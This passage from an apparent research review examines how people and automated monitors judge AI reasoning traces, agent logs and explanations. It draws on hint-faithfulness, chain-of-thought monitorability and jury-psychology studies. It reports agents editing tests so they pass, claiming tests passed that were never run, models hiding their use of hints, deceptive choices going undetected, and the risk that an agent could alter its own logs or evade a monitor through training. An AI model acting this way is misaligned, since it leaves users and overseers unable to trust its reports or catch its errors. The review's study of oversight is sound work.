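4. Check whether its account mentions the hint.

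If the hint changed the answer and the account doesn't mention it, the account has left out something that mattered.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, showing that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When training increased the models' use of hints, they mentioned that use less than 2% of the time.

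Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. An AI judge decided that the trace acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates from 40% to 90% across models. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was an answer key obtained without authorisation, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

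For most users, Young's comparison of traces with final answers matters more. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87% of the traces but only 29% of the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know. Models may instead omit the hint because answers are short and it isn't treated as worth including. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

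It's hard to say whether models have become more faithful since 2025, because the rates depend heavily on who or what does the judging. In Young (2026), *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, three automatic methods rated the same 10,276 traces as 74%, 83% and 70% faithful. For hints that cited a professor, the rate was 97% by a method that mostly looked for a mention of the professor, and 54% by one that checked whether the model had relied on the professor's opinion. One Qwen model ranked first out of 12 by one method and seventh by another.

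Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also had trouble reproducing Anthropic's 39% faithfulness figure for DeepSeek R1. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the model far more faithful than Anthropic had. The older Claude 3 Opus, given the same traces, produced a figure close to Anthropic's.

Redwood tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its recent models used hints too rarely for the test to work, but Redwood found that every model still followed some wrong hints. GPT-5 mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. For the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, Redwood could see only summaries. When a summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may not have mentioned it or the summary may have left it out, and users of these models can't tell which.

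### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of unfaithfulness?

An account can leave out the hint and still be accurate about what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test confuses incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones. They took traces from three small models that had failed the test and replaced each trace with three dots. In some settings this changed the answer in 20% to 40% of cases, so the models had been using traces that didn't mention the hint. A 2026 version of the paper extends the argument to reasoning models and adds that it claims only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful.

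That claim seems right, but another part of their evidence is weaker. When they sampled many traces for each question, the chance that at least one trace in 16 mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and one kind of hint. They take this as a sign that the model needed more room for its explanation. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its traces will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, and a rater normally sees only one trace. For other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

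METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a more practical objection. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. A model that could hide reasoning that takes several steps, as planning sabotage presumably would, is more worrying.

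METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the reasoning trace plausibly left out both the main steps of solving the clue and any mention of using it. This standard is looser than the usual test's, because a trace can pass without mentioning that there was a clue.

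METR also asked a second model to judge from the trace whether the answer had come from a clue, without showing it the clue. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the first model had used a clue and 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. It did almost as well when the clue was simple and the trace never mentioned it. Presumably a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the trace doesn't show the work needed to reach it.

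These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the problems were too hard for the models to solve without them, which made clue use easier to spot. If only 1% of runs used a clue, about 21% of the runs this detector flagged would actually have used one.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested a similar idea on eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their simple hint gave the answer outright. A complex hint might give it as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to answer C.

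Dhoot and colleagues measured hidden hint use as the share of questions where the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the share where it chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models but was still 17 points for one Qwen model. The models may have been unable to work out the complex hints silently, or less likely to follow them once they had to write out the steps, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

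Models also differ in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Most of the models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. A rater therefore can't assume that a task that forced one model to show its reasoning will force another to. Models often wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that this is apparently a habit, which training a model against a monitor could remove.

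Traces can also fail to reveal a decision when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. They cut off each trace before it revealed the choice and asked another model to predict the choice. The predictions were right for 97% of the traces that led to an honest choice and 53% of those that led to a deceptive one. The traces often read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

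The predictor forecast honesty after 97% of the honest traces and 47% of the deceptive ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −0.9. The traces therefore contained useful evidence, but the predictor was strongly biased towards forecasting honesty and missed almost half of the deceptive choices. Yuan and colleagues describe its result on the deceptive traces as no better than chance, which understates its performance because it rarely forecast deception after honest traces.

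### What logs leave out

A log records an agent's actions but not the reasons for them, and the surrounding text often doesn't give the reasons either. Only 670 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions included any of the agent's thinking, and those passages had a median length of 40 characters. GUI-Odyssey, a set of recordings of agents using screens that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered, stores only the type of each action and its screen coordinates, with none of the agent's words.

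Logs can also leave out details of actions and results. Yang and colleagues began with 395 disputed claims that the agent had eventually taken back or corrected. Even then, they couldn't classify the error in 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. Claims about totals can be especially hard to check. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample reported adding 62 tests, while the log showed a handful of edits and a saved version. A single edit can add many tests, so readers can't confirm or refute the number by counting log entries.

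People tend to judge an agent's report better when they check for actions missing from its log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the only commands in its log were text searches of the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its log had no command that would have done so. Both claims appear false if the logs are complete, but the agents may have done what they reported if the logs leave out some commands.

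A rater also cannot always assume that a log is intact, because an agent with enough access may be able to alter the records of its own work.

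## How readers build a story from fragments

A developer who reads "Fixed. All tests pass." in the delivery-charge example will probably picture an agent that found the fault in the code, corrected it and ran the tests to check. Neither the code nor the fault is in the report, so the developer fills in both, and gets the important part wrong, because the agent edited the test instead of fixing the code.

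Readers pick out some details, add causes and motives that link them, and then treat the story's coherence as a sign that it is true. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly in people judging trials. Of the experiments below, only the one by Levy and colleagues used text written by an AI system. The others used trials, a news article and household objects, so applying their results to AI records is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

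### Jurors and the story model

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the *story model* in the 1980s to explain how jurors reach verdicts. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe three steps:

1. The juror builds a story that explains the evidence.
2. The juror learns from the judge what each possible verdict requires.
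3. The juror picks the verdict that best matches the story.

On this account jurors judge the story they have built, and the evidence affects the verdict only through that story.

Trial evidence almost forces jurors to build a story. The evidence is extensive and arrives out of order, each witness saw only part of what happened, and the meaning of one statement depends on several others. Witnesses rarely give direct evidence of motives. Jurors organise the evidence using what they know about similar events and their expectation that a story has a triggering event, a goal, actions and consequences. An agent's log is also long and incomplete, and it usually leaves out the agent's reasons, but it is already in time order.

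Jurors also have templates for particular crimes. Many people expect a kidnapping to involve a stolen child, a ransom note and a money drop, and Hastie and Pennington report that kidnappings without these features lead to fewer convictions. Raters may have similar templates for failure. Someone who expects a failing agent to crash or produce gibberish may not recognise failure in an agent that runs smoothly but changes a test.

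In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) showed people from jury pools a film of a murder trial and interviewed them at length about their verdicts. The jurors remembered the evidence as a story, and those who reached different verdicts had different stories. Their understanding of the verdict definitions and the standard of proof was not related to how they voted.

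According to the Geophysical Institute's *Psychology in the Jury Room*, 45% of the events jurors cited in explaining their verdicts never appeared in the testimony. The jurors had been paying attention, since together they recalled 93% of the facts. They added events because the facts alone didn't explain what happened.

The defendant had argued with the victim in a bar and later stabbed him in the car park, but the testimony did not establish whether he had gone home for the knife or had been carrying it all evening. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume he had gone home for it, which made the killing look planned. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry a knife.

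Interviews can't show whether the story or the verdict came first, because a juror might settle on a verdict and then make up a story to justify it. One of the two experiments that Pennington and Hastie published in 1988, summarised in OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), has the same problem. Participants read 119 statements from a real murder trial, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty were more likely to "remember" statements they had never read that fitted the prosecution's story, and those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's.

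The other experiment is stronger evidence because Pennington and Hastie changed the order of the statements. When the prosecution's evidence came in the order of its story and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of participants voted guilty. With the orders swapped, 31% did. This difference of 47 percentage points apparently came just from making one side's story easier to assemble. Participants were also most confident in their verdicts when they had heard the evidence in story order.

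If this carries over to AI records, an agent's closing message has an advantage over its log because the message is already a complete story, while readers have to piece together any competing story from scattered log entries.

Hastie and Pennington based the model mainly on ordinary criminal trials, and a few of their jurors didn't reason this way. In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), 15 of 20 students who thought aloud about lawsuits against companies relied mainly on a narrative. They inferred many of its links, most often by attributing greed to the company, so people readily attribute a motive to something that isn't a person.

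How often people give a verdict also affects how they reach it. In later experiments by Pennington and Hastie, the story model described people who gave one judgement at the end, while those who gave one after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running estimate. A developer who approves an agent's actions one by one may therefore judge them differently from a developer who reads only the closing report.

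### Why a coherent story feels true

According to Hastie and Pennington, jurors are more confident in a story when it accounts for the evidence, has no missing parts, is consistent with itself, resembles things they already believe happen, and has no serious rival. Only the first criterion involves comparing the story with the evidence in the case, and a false story can easily meet the next three. Jurors also give too little weight to how credible each source is and how strong each inference is.

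"Fixed. All tests pass." does well by these standards because it is complete, consistent and what a developer expects to read, and nothing in it suggests a different story.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned how misleading this kind of confidence can be when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes a test in which groups of eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without the log touching the wall or the ground. The assessors noted who led, who sulked and who gave up, and felt that they had seen each man's true character. Regular feedback showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, yet they felt just as sure about the next group.

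Kahneman concludes that confidence is a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. People build the best story they can from the information they have and don't allow for what is missing. He calls this rule "What you see is all there is."

He does think some quick judgements deserve trust, if the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the person has learned from good feedback. People who rate agents' work often lack that feedback. They find out about a crash at once, but a charge wrong by two pounds may go unnoticed for months, and a false account of why the agent did something may never be discovered.

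Kahneman's army story is only an anecdote, but Brenner, Koehler and Tversky tested the idea directly in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996). They gave 137 students six short legal cases. Every student read the background. Some also read both sides' arguments, some read only one side's, and some read neither. Each student then predicted how many out of 20 people who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number.

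| What students read | Average prediction (votes for the plaintiff) | Average width of the 90% range | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who read one side leaned towards it, even though the instructions for every case reminded them that the voters had seen more than they had. They also gave narrower ranges than students who had read everything, which suggests they were more confident. The difference was well under one vote, and only those who read the plaintiff's side were less accurate, but missing half the arguments should make people less confident.

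The students who read only the background had the least information, yet their ranges were a little wider than those of students who had read one side. This fits the idea that confidence comes from hearing a consistent case, and that having less to read isn't enough to produce it.

Brenner and colleagues repeated the test with actors playing lawyers on video. The gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about three votes to about five, and one-sided viewers again gave narrower ranges. In a final experiment, 60% of participants said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. This is the right principle, but the other experiments suggest they would not have followed it.

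Half the participants in that final experiment first rated how strong the unseen side's arguments were likely to be. The gap between the one-sided groups was 2.7 votes among participants who gave this rating and 7.1 among those who didn't. On average, the raters expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker, so the other participants had probably failed to think about it rather than dismissed it.

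In *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, jurors who built a single story from selected evidence, without acknowledging anything that conflicted with it, tended to be very certain. *Evidence coverage and argument skills* found that the jurors surest of their verdicts were not those who used the most evidence. A rater's certainty about an agent's report may therefore be a poor indicator of how much of the record the rater considered.

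### Feeling informed with half the facts

The students in those experiments knew that something was missing, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who didn't in *The illusion of information adequacy*. The researchers asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. The full article had three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. One group read all seven points, a second read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and a third read only the neutral point and the arguments against.

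People who had read four of the seven points rated the adequacy of their information as highly as people who had read all seven, and felt just as competent to decide. But about 88% of those who read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read everything and 23% of those who read the case against. People who read only one side were more confident than those who read everything, at 71 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale.

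Gehlbach and colleagues recognise that this may seem obvious, because the participants could not have known that they had seen only part of the article. Their measure of adequacy also asked whether the information was relevant, believable and trustworthy, and three good arguments can meet all of those criteria. When participants were asked more directly whether they understood enough of the key details, the results were similar, averaging around two-thirds in every group.

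A larger problem is that the shorter articles were also one-sided, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer facts from the effect of having facts that all agree. Results from Brenner and colleagues suggest that agreement matters more for confidence. Agents' reports often have both features. They are short, and their errors mostly overstate success, judging by the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified.

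The most encouraging result came from the half of the one-sided readers who went on to read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first opinions. About two-thirds did keep their original recommendation, but enough switched that both groups ended up close to those who had read everything from the start. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. These people had no stake in the invented school, and a developer who wants to finish for the day may be harder to persuade. Still, the result suggests that much of the harm from incomplete reports occurs because readers see no reason to look further.

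### Feeling that one understands

People can also overrate how well they understand the facts they do have. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

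People rated their understanding of how things work lower after they had tried to explain it. A later estimate from two of the studies put the drop at 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The usual explanation is that people know roughly what a thing does and what kind of mechanism it has, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots. An agent's log is like a plot because it lists events in order, but knowing why one action led to the next is knowledge of a mechanism. If the analogy holds, raters should be better at judging whether they have followed the events than whether they understand the reasons for them. A rater who feels sure of the reasons could try writing them out step by step, which is how Rozenblit and Keil's participants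 discovered gaps in their understanding.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy answers from AI will make these illusions worse, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. This seems plausible, but it is still a prediction.

### Testing readers on AI reasoning

Levy and colleagues tested whether the story people take from a reasoning trace matches how the model used the text. They recruited 80 people with university degrees and English as their first language, and offered bonuses for high scores. Everyone answered the same 50 questions, which came from 30 traces that the models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems.

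The right answers came from deleting sentences: sentence *t* depends on an earlier sentence *c* if deleting *c* changes the meaning of what the model writes in place of *t*. In symbols:

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where q is the maths problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before *t*, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The definition leaves out the sentence immediately before *t*, because a model that has just lost its last sentence would simply write that sentence again.

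In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. At one point the trace says, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write that:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
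- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it contains the fact that the later sentence repeats. Without C, the model begins a sentence about what it should find first. Participants saw the start of this replacement sentence as a hint.

On average, participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Their scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

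Agreement didn't help much. Widely shared answers were 40% accurate, but that figure comes from only 25 questions, 10 of which were answered correctly. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which must be a mistake, because 42% of 25 isn't a whole number.) Random guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time, so it is hard to tell whether a shared answer is slightly informative or not informative at all.

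Background made no detectable difference. People with science or engineering backgrounds scored 28% and others 30%, and people who had seen reasoning traces before did no better than people who hadn't. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that no amount of expertise would help. That inference is too broad, because they compared graduates with other graduates and none of the comparisons singled out people who study how language models work.

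Participants typically spent 52 seconds on a question, and their slower answers were no more accurate than their quick ones. This suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the low scores. Extra time could still help, though, because people may spend longer on harder questions.

Which model had written the trace was the only factor that affected scores. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's traces and 21% on Qwen's, so the overall figure of 29% averages one result clearly above chance and another slightly below it. The below-chance score suggests that something about the Qwen questions drew people towards wrong answers, but everyone saw the same questions, so a few misleading ones could account for it.

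### Did the test measure reasoning or wording?

Participants may have looked for the sentence that logically supports the later one, while the test measured which deletion changed the model's next words. In the sprint example, the 60 metres are also in the problem, so the model loses no information when B is deleted. Someone who chose B correctly identified where the trace states that fact, and misjudged only what the model would do without the sentence.

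Some of Levy and colleagues' published examples support this objection. In a problem about dance classes, the model wrote that 16 divided by 4 is 4. When an earlier sentence proposing to calculate 25% of 16 was left out, it instead began working out the same quantity using 0.25. The test counted this as dependence on the earlier sentence, although the method had changed only slightly.

In a problem about a file download, the deleted sentence proposed breaking the problem into parts, and the model's new sentence proposed breaking it down step by step. The model was replacing the missing proposal, which doesn't show that its original sentence depended on the deleted one.

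Turning off the randomness in the model's output may also exaggerate small effects, because the model then always writes the most likely next word. If "Wait" has a 41% chance and "Therefore" has 40%, a trivial deletion can reverse their order and change the rest of the sentence, even though the probabilities have hardly changed. Generating each sentence many times with the randomness on would show whether a deletion made a large difference or only reversed two nearly equal probabilities.

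The objection doesn't explain everything. Participants were instructed to identify the sentence whose absence would change the model's output, which is what the test measured. They also had the hint, and in the download question most people chose another option even though the hint closely resembled the correct one.

In another question, the model calculated that 16 glasses would cost $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Deleting "Okay, let's see" from the top of the trace was enough to make the model state its conclusion instead of checking. Most participants thought the check depended on a sentence that calculated the discounted price, which fits a plausible story in which a tricky discount made the model doubt its sum. That story was wrong about what prompted the check, even if the model was almost equally likely to check or to state its conclusion.

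The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting which sentences in a trace affect what the model writes next, at least for these models and problems. A reader's claim that the model wrote one sentence because of another is therefore a guess, even when most readers agree with it. Levy and colleagues didn't test whether people can tell if the arithmetic is right or which facts the final answer depended on.

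The problems were also very easy, and both models solved all of them. The models probably didn't need much of their traces to do so, which makes them less likely to have depended on the content of any one sentence. METR found traces far more informative on problems that models couldn't solve without writing out their work, so readers might do better on those problems. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other domains but didn't test any.

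People do use the deletion test on their own in other settings. When Hastie asked students to think aloud about the company lawsuits, 12 of the 20 considered whether the company had caused the harm, and 7 of those 12 imagined what would have happened without the company's action. One such question is whether the assault would have happened if the shopping centre had hired more guards. The students could reason about this because they knew something about guards and criminals, but few people know what a language model does when "Okay, let's see" is deleted.

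### Text that isn't written as a story

A follow-up paper, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), suggests a reason for the mismatch. A model writes its trace one small piece at a time, and nothing carries over from one piece to the next except the text so far. The paper compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word before each reset. You would write whatever helped you continue, which might be very different from what would help a stranger follow your thinking.

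They argue that readers make two mistakes. The first is to assume that the trace is complete. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers to produce 42, but the list doesn't contain the calculation, and several programs could produce the same list.

The second mistake is to assume that a model's words mean what the reader would mean by them. A program could store each Catalan number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract ten whenever it needed the real value. It would work just as well, but anyone who read the stored numbers literally would get every one wrong. Similarly, a model's sentence about reconsidering an approach might have some function other than expressing doubt.

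This warning is useful, but the paper shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does. The plain Catalan list is also quite informative, since a reader who knows the sequence can check every entry. The paper treats it as settled that traces don't faithfully explain a model's reasoning, but the planted-hint experiments and METR's results suggest that this depends on the task. The paper is therefore a stronger argument against treating a trace as a literal record of the model's reasoning than against reading traces at all.

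Agent logs would allow a fairer version of the deletion test. Researchers could remove the result of one action, such as the contents of a file the agent had read, rerun the agent from that point, and see whether its next action changed. They could then ask raters to predict whether it had. A changed action usually matters more to a user than a changed sentence. The test would also show whether people misread logs as badly as they misread these traces.

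## How an explanation changes belief in an answer

A reader who misunderstands why a model wrote a sentence may still use the explanation to check the answer. Someone who knows algebra can spot a dropped minus sign without knowing why the model dropped it. An explanation could therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it could also make them accept more answers of both kinds. Better discrimination appears as higher sensitivity (d′), and greater acceptance as a lower response bias (c). A study that reports only how much people trusted the answers can't show which of these effects occurred.

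### Five ways to present the same answers

Palod and colleagues tested this with hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a problem but usually couldn't solve it. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

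There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace
- a one-sided rationale, which another model wrote when asked to explain why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

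Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's figures don't fit this conclusion well. The group that saw only the answer, with no explanation, had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting answers at random would give a false trust of 50%, which is only slightly worse.

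The published precision and recall are enough to calculate d′ and c, with "right" in place of "honest". Recall is H, the share of right answers that people accepted. Precision (P) is the share of accepted answers that were right. Half the answers were right, so P = H / (H + F), which gives F = H(1 − P) / P. For the trace group, H is 0.760 and P is 0.579, so F is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or 0.553. That makes d′ about 0.57 and c about −0.42.

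| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 43.6% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Answer and one-sided rationale | 75% | 58% | 43.9% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

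All four groups that saw an explanation had a higher d′ than the group that saw only the answer, and the trace group had the highest. The trace group accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 76% of the right ones. If the trace had only made people more accepting, they would have accepted about 63% of the right ones. By these figures, the traces made people more likely to accept answers and also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

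People who read a trace and people who read a two-sided explanation had nearly the same d′ and differed mainly in c. Those who read both sides were about as cautious as people who read no explanation, while trace readers accepted more answers. Which is better depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. When half of the answers were wrong, trace readers and two-sided readers each judged about 60% correctly. If only a tenth were wrong and each group accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, trace readers would judge 73% correctly and two-sided readers 66%, but trace readers would still accept more of the wrong answers.

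An argument against an answer can also make people cautious without containing any real evidence. In one published example, a model solves an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes that would have led to a different result, such as misusing a symmetry rule. The solution contains none of these mistakes, and someone could write a similar list about almost any answer.

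These results come from only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group. If we treat every judgement as independent, each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36, and the 0.38 gap between the trace and the answer alone has a margin of about ±0.5. The experiment therefore can't establish whether traces help.

The paper's statistical tests support the same conclusion. Palod and colleagues found practically no difference in accuracy between the trace and two-sided groups (an odds ratio of 1.01). Their regression found the two-sided group more accurate than the answer-only group (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same appendix gives a range of −3 to +17 percentage points for that difference. Their strongest result about acceptance is that people accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided rationale than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.017). This is one of twelve such comparisons,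 so it also needs to be replicated.

After each judgement, participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided rationales and only 56.5% of the traces, although the rationales came from a different model and had nothing to do with how R1 reached the answer.

For the trace group, the published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

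| Was the trace helpful? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, while those who didn't were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But people rated the trace's helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

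### When readers can check the explanation

Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't check, so that they would have to rely on the explanation. This isolates persuasion, but it leaves out probably the main way an explanation helps, which is by letting people check the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite Fok and Weld's finding that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

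An experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. Each of 800 people saw a picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the sound cases. These rates give a d′ for detecting an error of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps.

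The difference may arise because some flaws are harder to notice than others. A reader can catch a contradiction by reading the text, and can often catch an invented detail by looking at the picture. Nothing in the text points to a missing step, so the reader has to know what should have been there. This is a problem for people who read agents' reports, which leave out most of what the agent did. Park, Deng and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

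They interpret their results more pessimistically, arguing that trust depends on whether people agree with the verdict, not on their scrutiny of the reasoning. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement (0.82), but people who reported an error also tended to trust the system less (−0.45). Average trust was 3.2 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.9 when a step was missing, and 2.3 or lower for contradictions and invented details. Participants seem to lower their trust when they notice a flaw but often fail to notice omissions.

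People with some knowledge of the subject can also check an answer directly. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without any explanation, and no group with an explanation did better. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 59% with the trace. Some of these subgroups are very small, but explanations plausibly help most when people know too little to judge the answer without one.

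### When the explanation is false

Explanations are most dangerous when they defend a false claim that the reader can't easily check. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed ratings from 589 people who judged how true news headlines seemed, from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations by GPT-3, an older language model.

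Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. To get explanations for these, the researchers gave GPT-3 a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is FALSE because...", or gave it a false headline and had it complete "This is TRUE because...". They call these explanations deceptive, although GPT-3 was only completing the sentences it was given.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation made both effects over 40% larger, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72. The researchers selected the explanations with an automatic ranking and then checked them by hand, so ordinary GPT-3 output might have been less persuasive.

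The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. The evidence is weaker because it compares how much each person's rating changed. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 out of 5. An honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. If people can already tell true headlines from false ones even slightly, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings. The researchers also didn't preregister this comparison. Comparing false explanations with bare labels avoids the problem of unequal room, because both push ratings in the same direction.

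Some readers noticed bad logic. Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true. "This is false because the minister denied it" would be invalid, since ministers sometimes deny true things. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, about as much as false explanations had added on average. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference.

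Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That might help a little, but a model can also write a valid argument from false premises, and then the reader has to know the facts. Thinking one knows them isn't enough, since participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference.

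### Length, tone and format

An explanation can also change people's confidence without giving them any useful information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are older models.

The probabilities that models assigned to their own answers helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the models' ordinary explanations did not convey most of that information to readers. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60.

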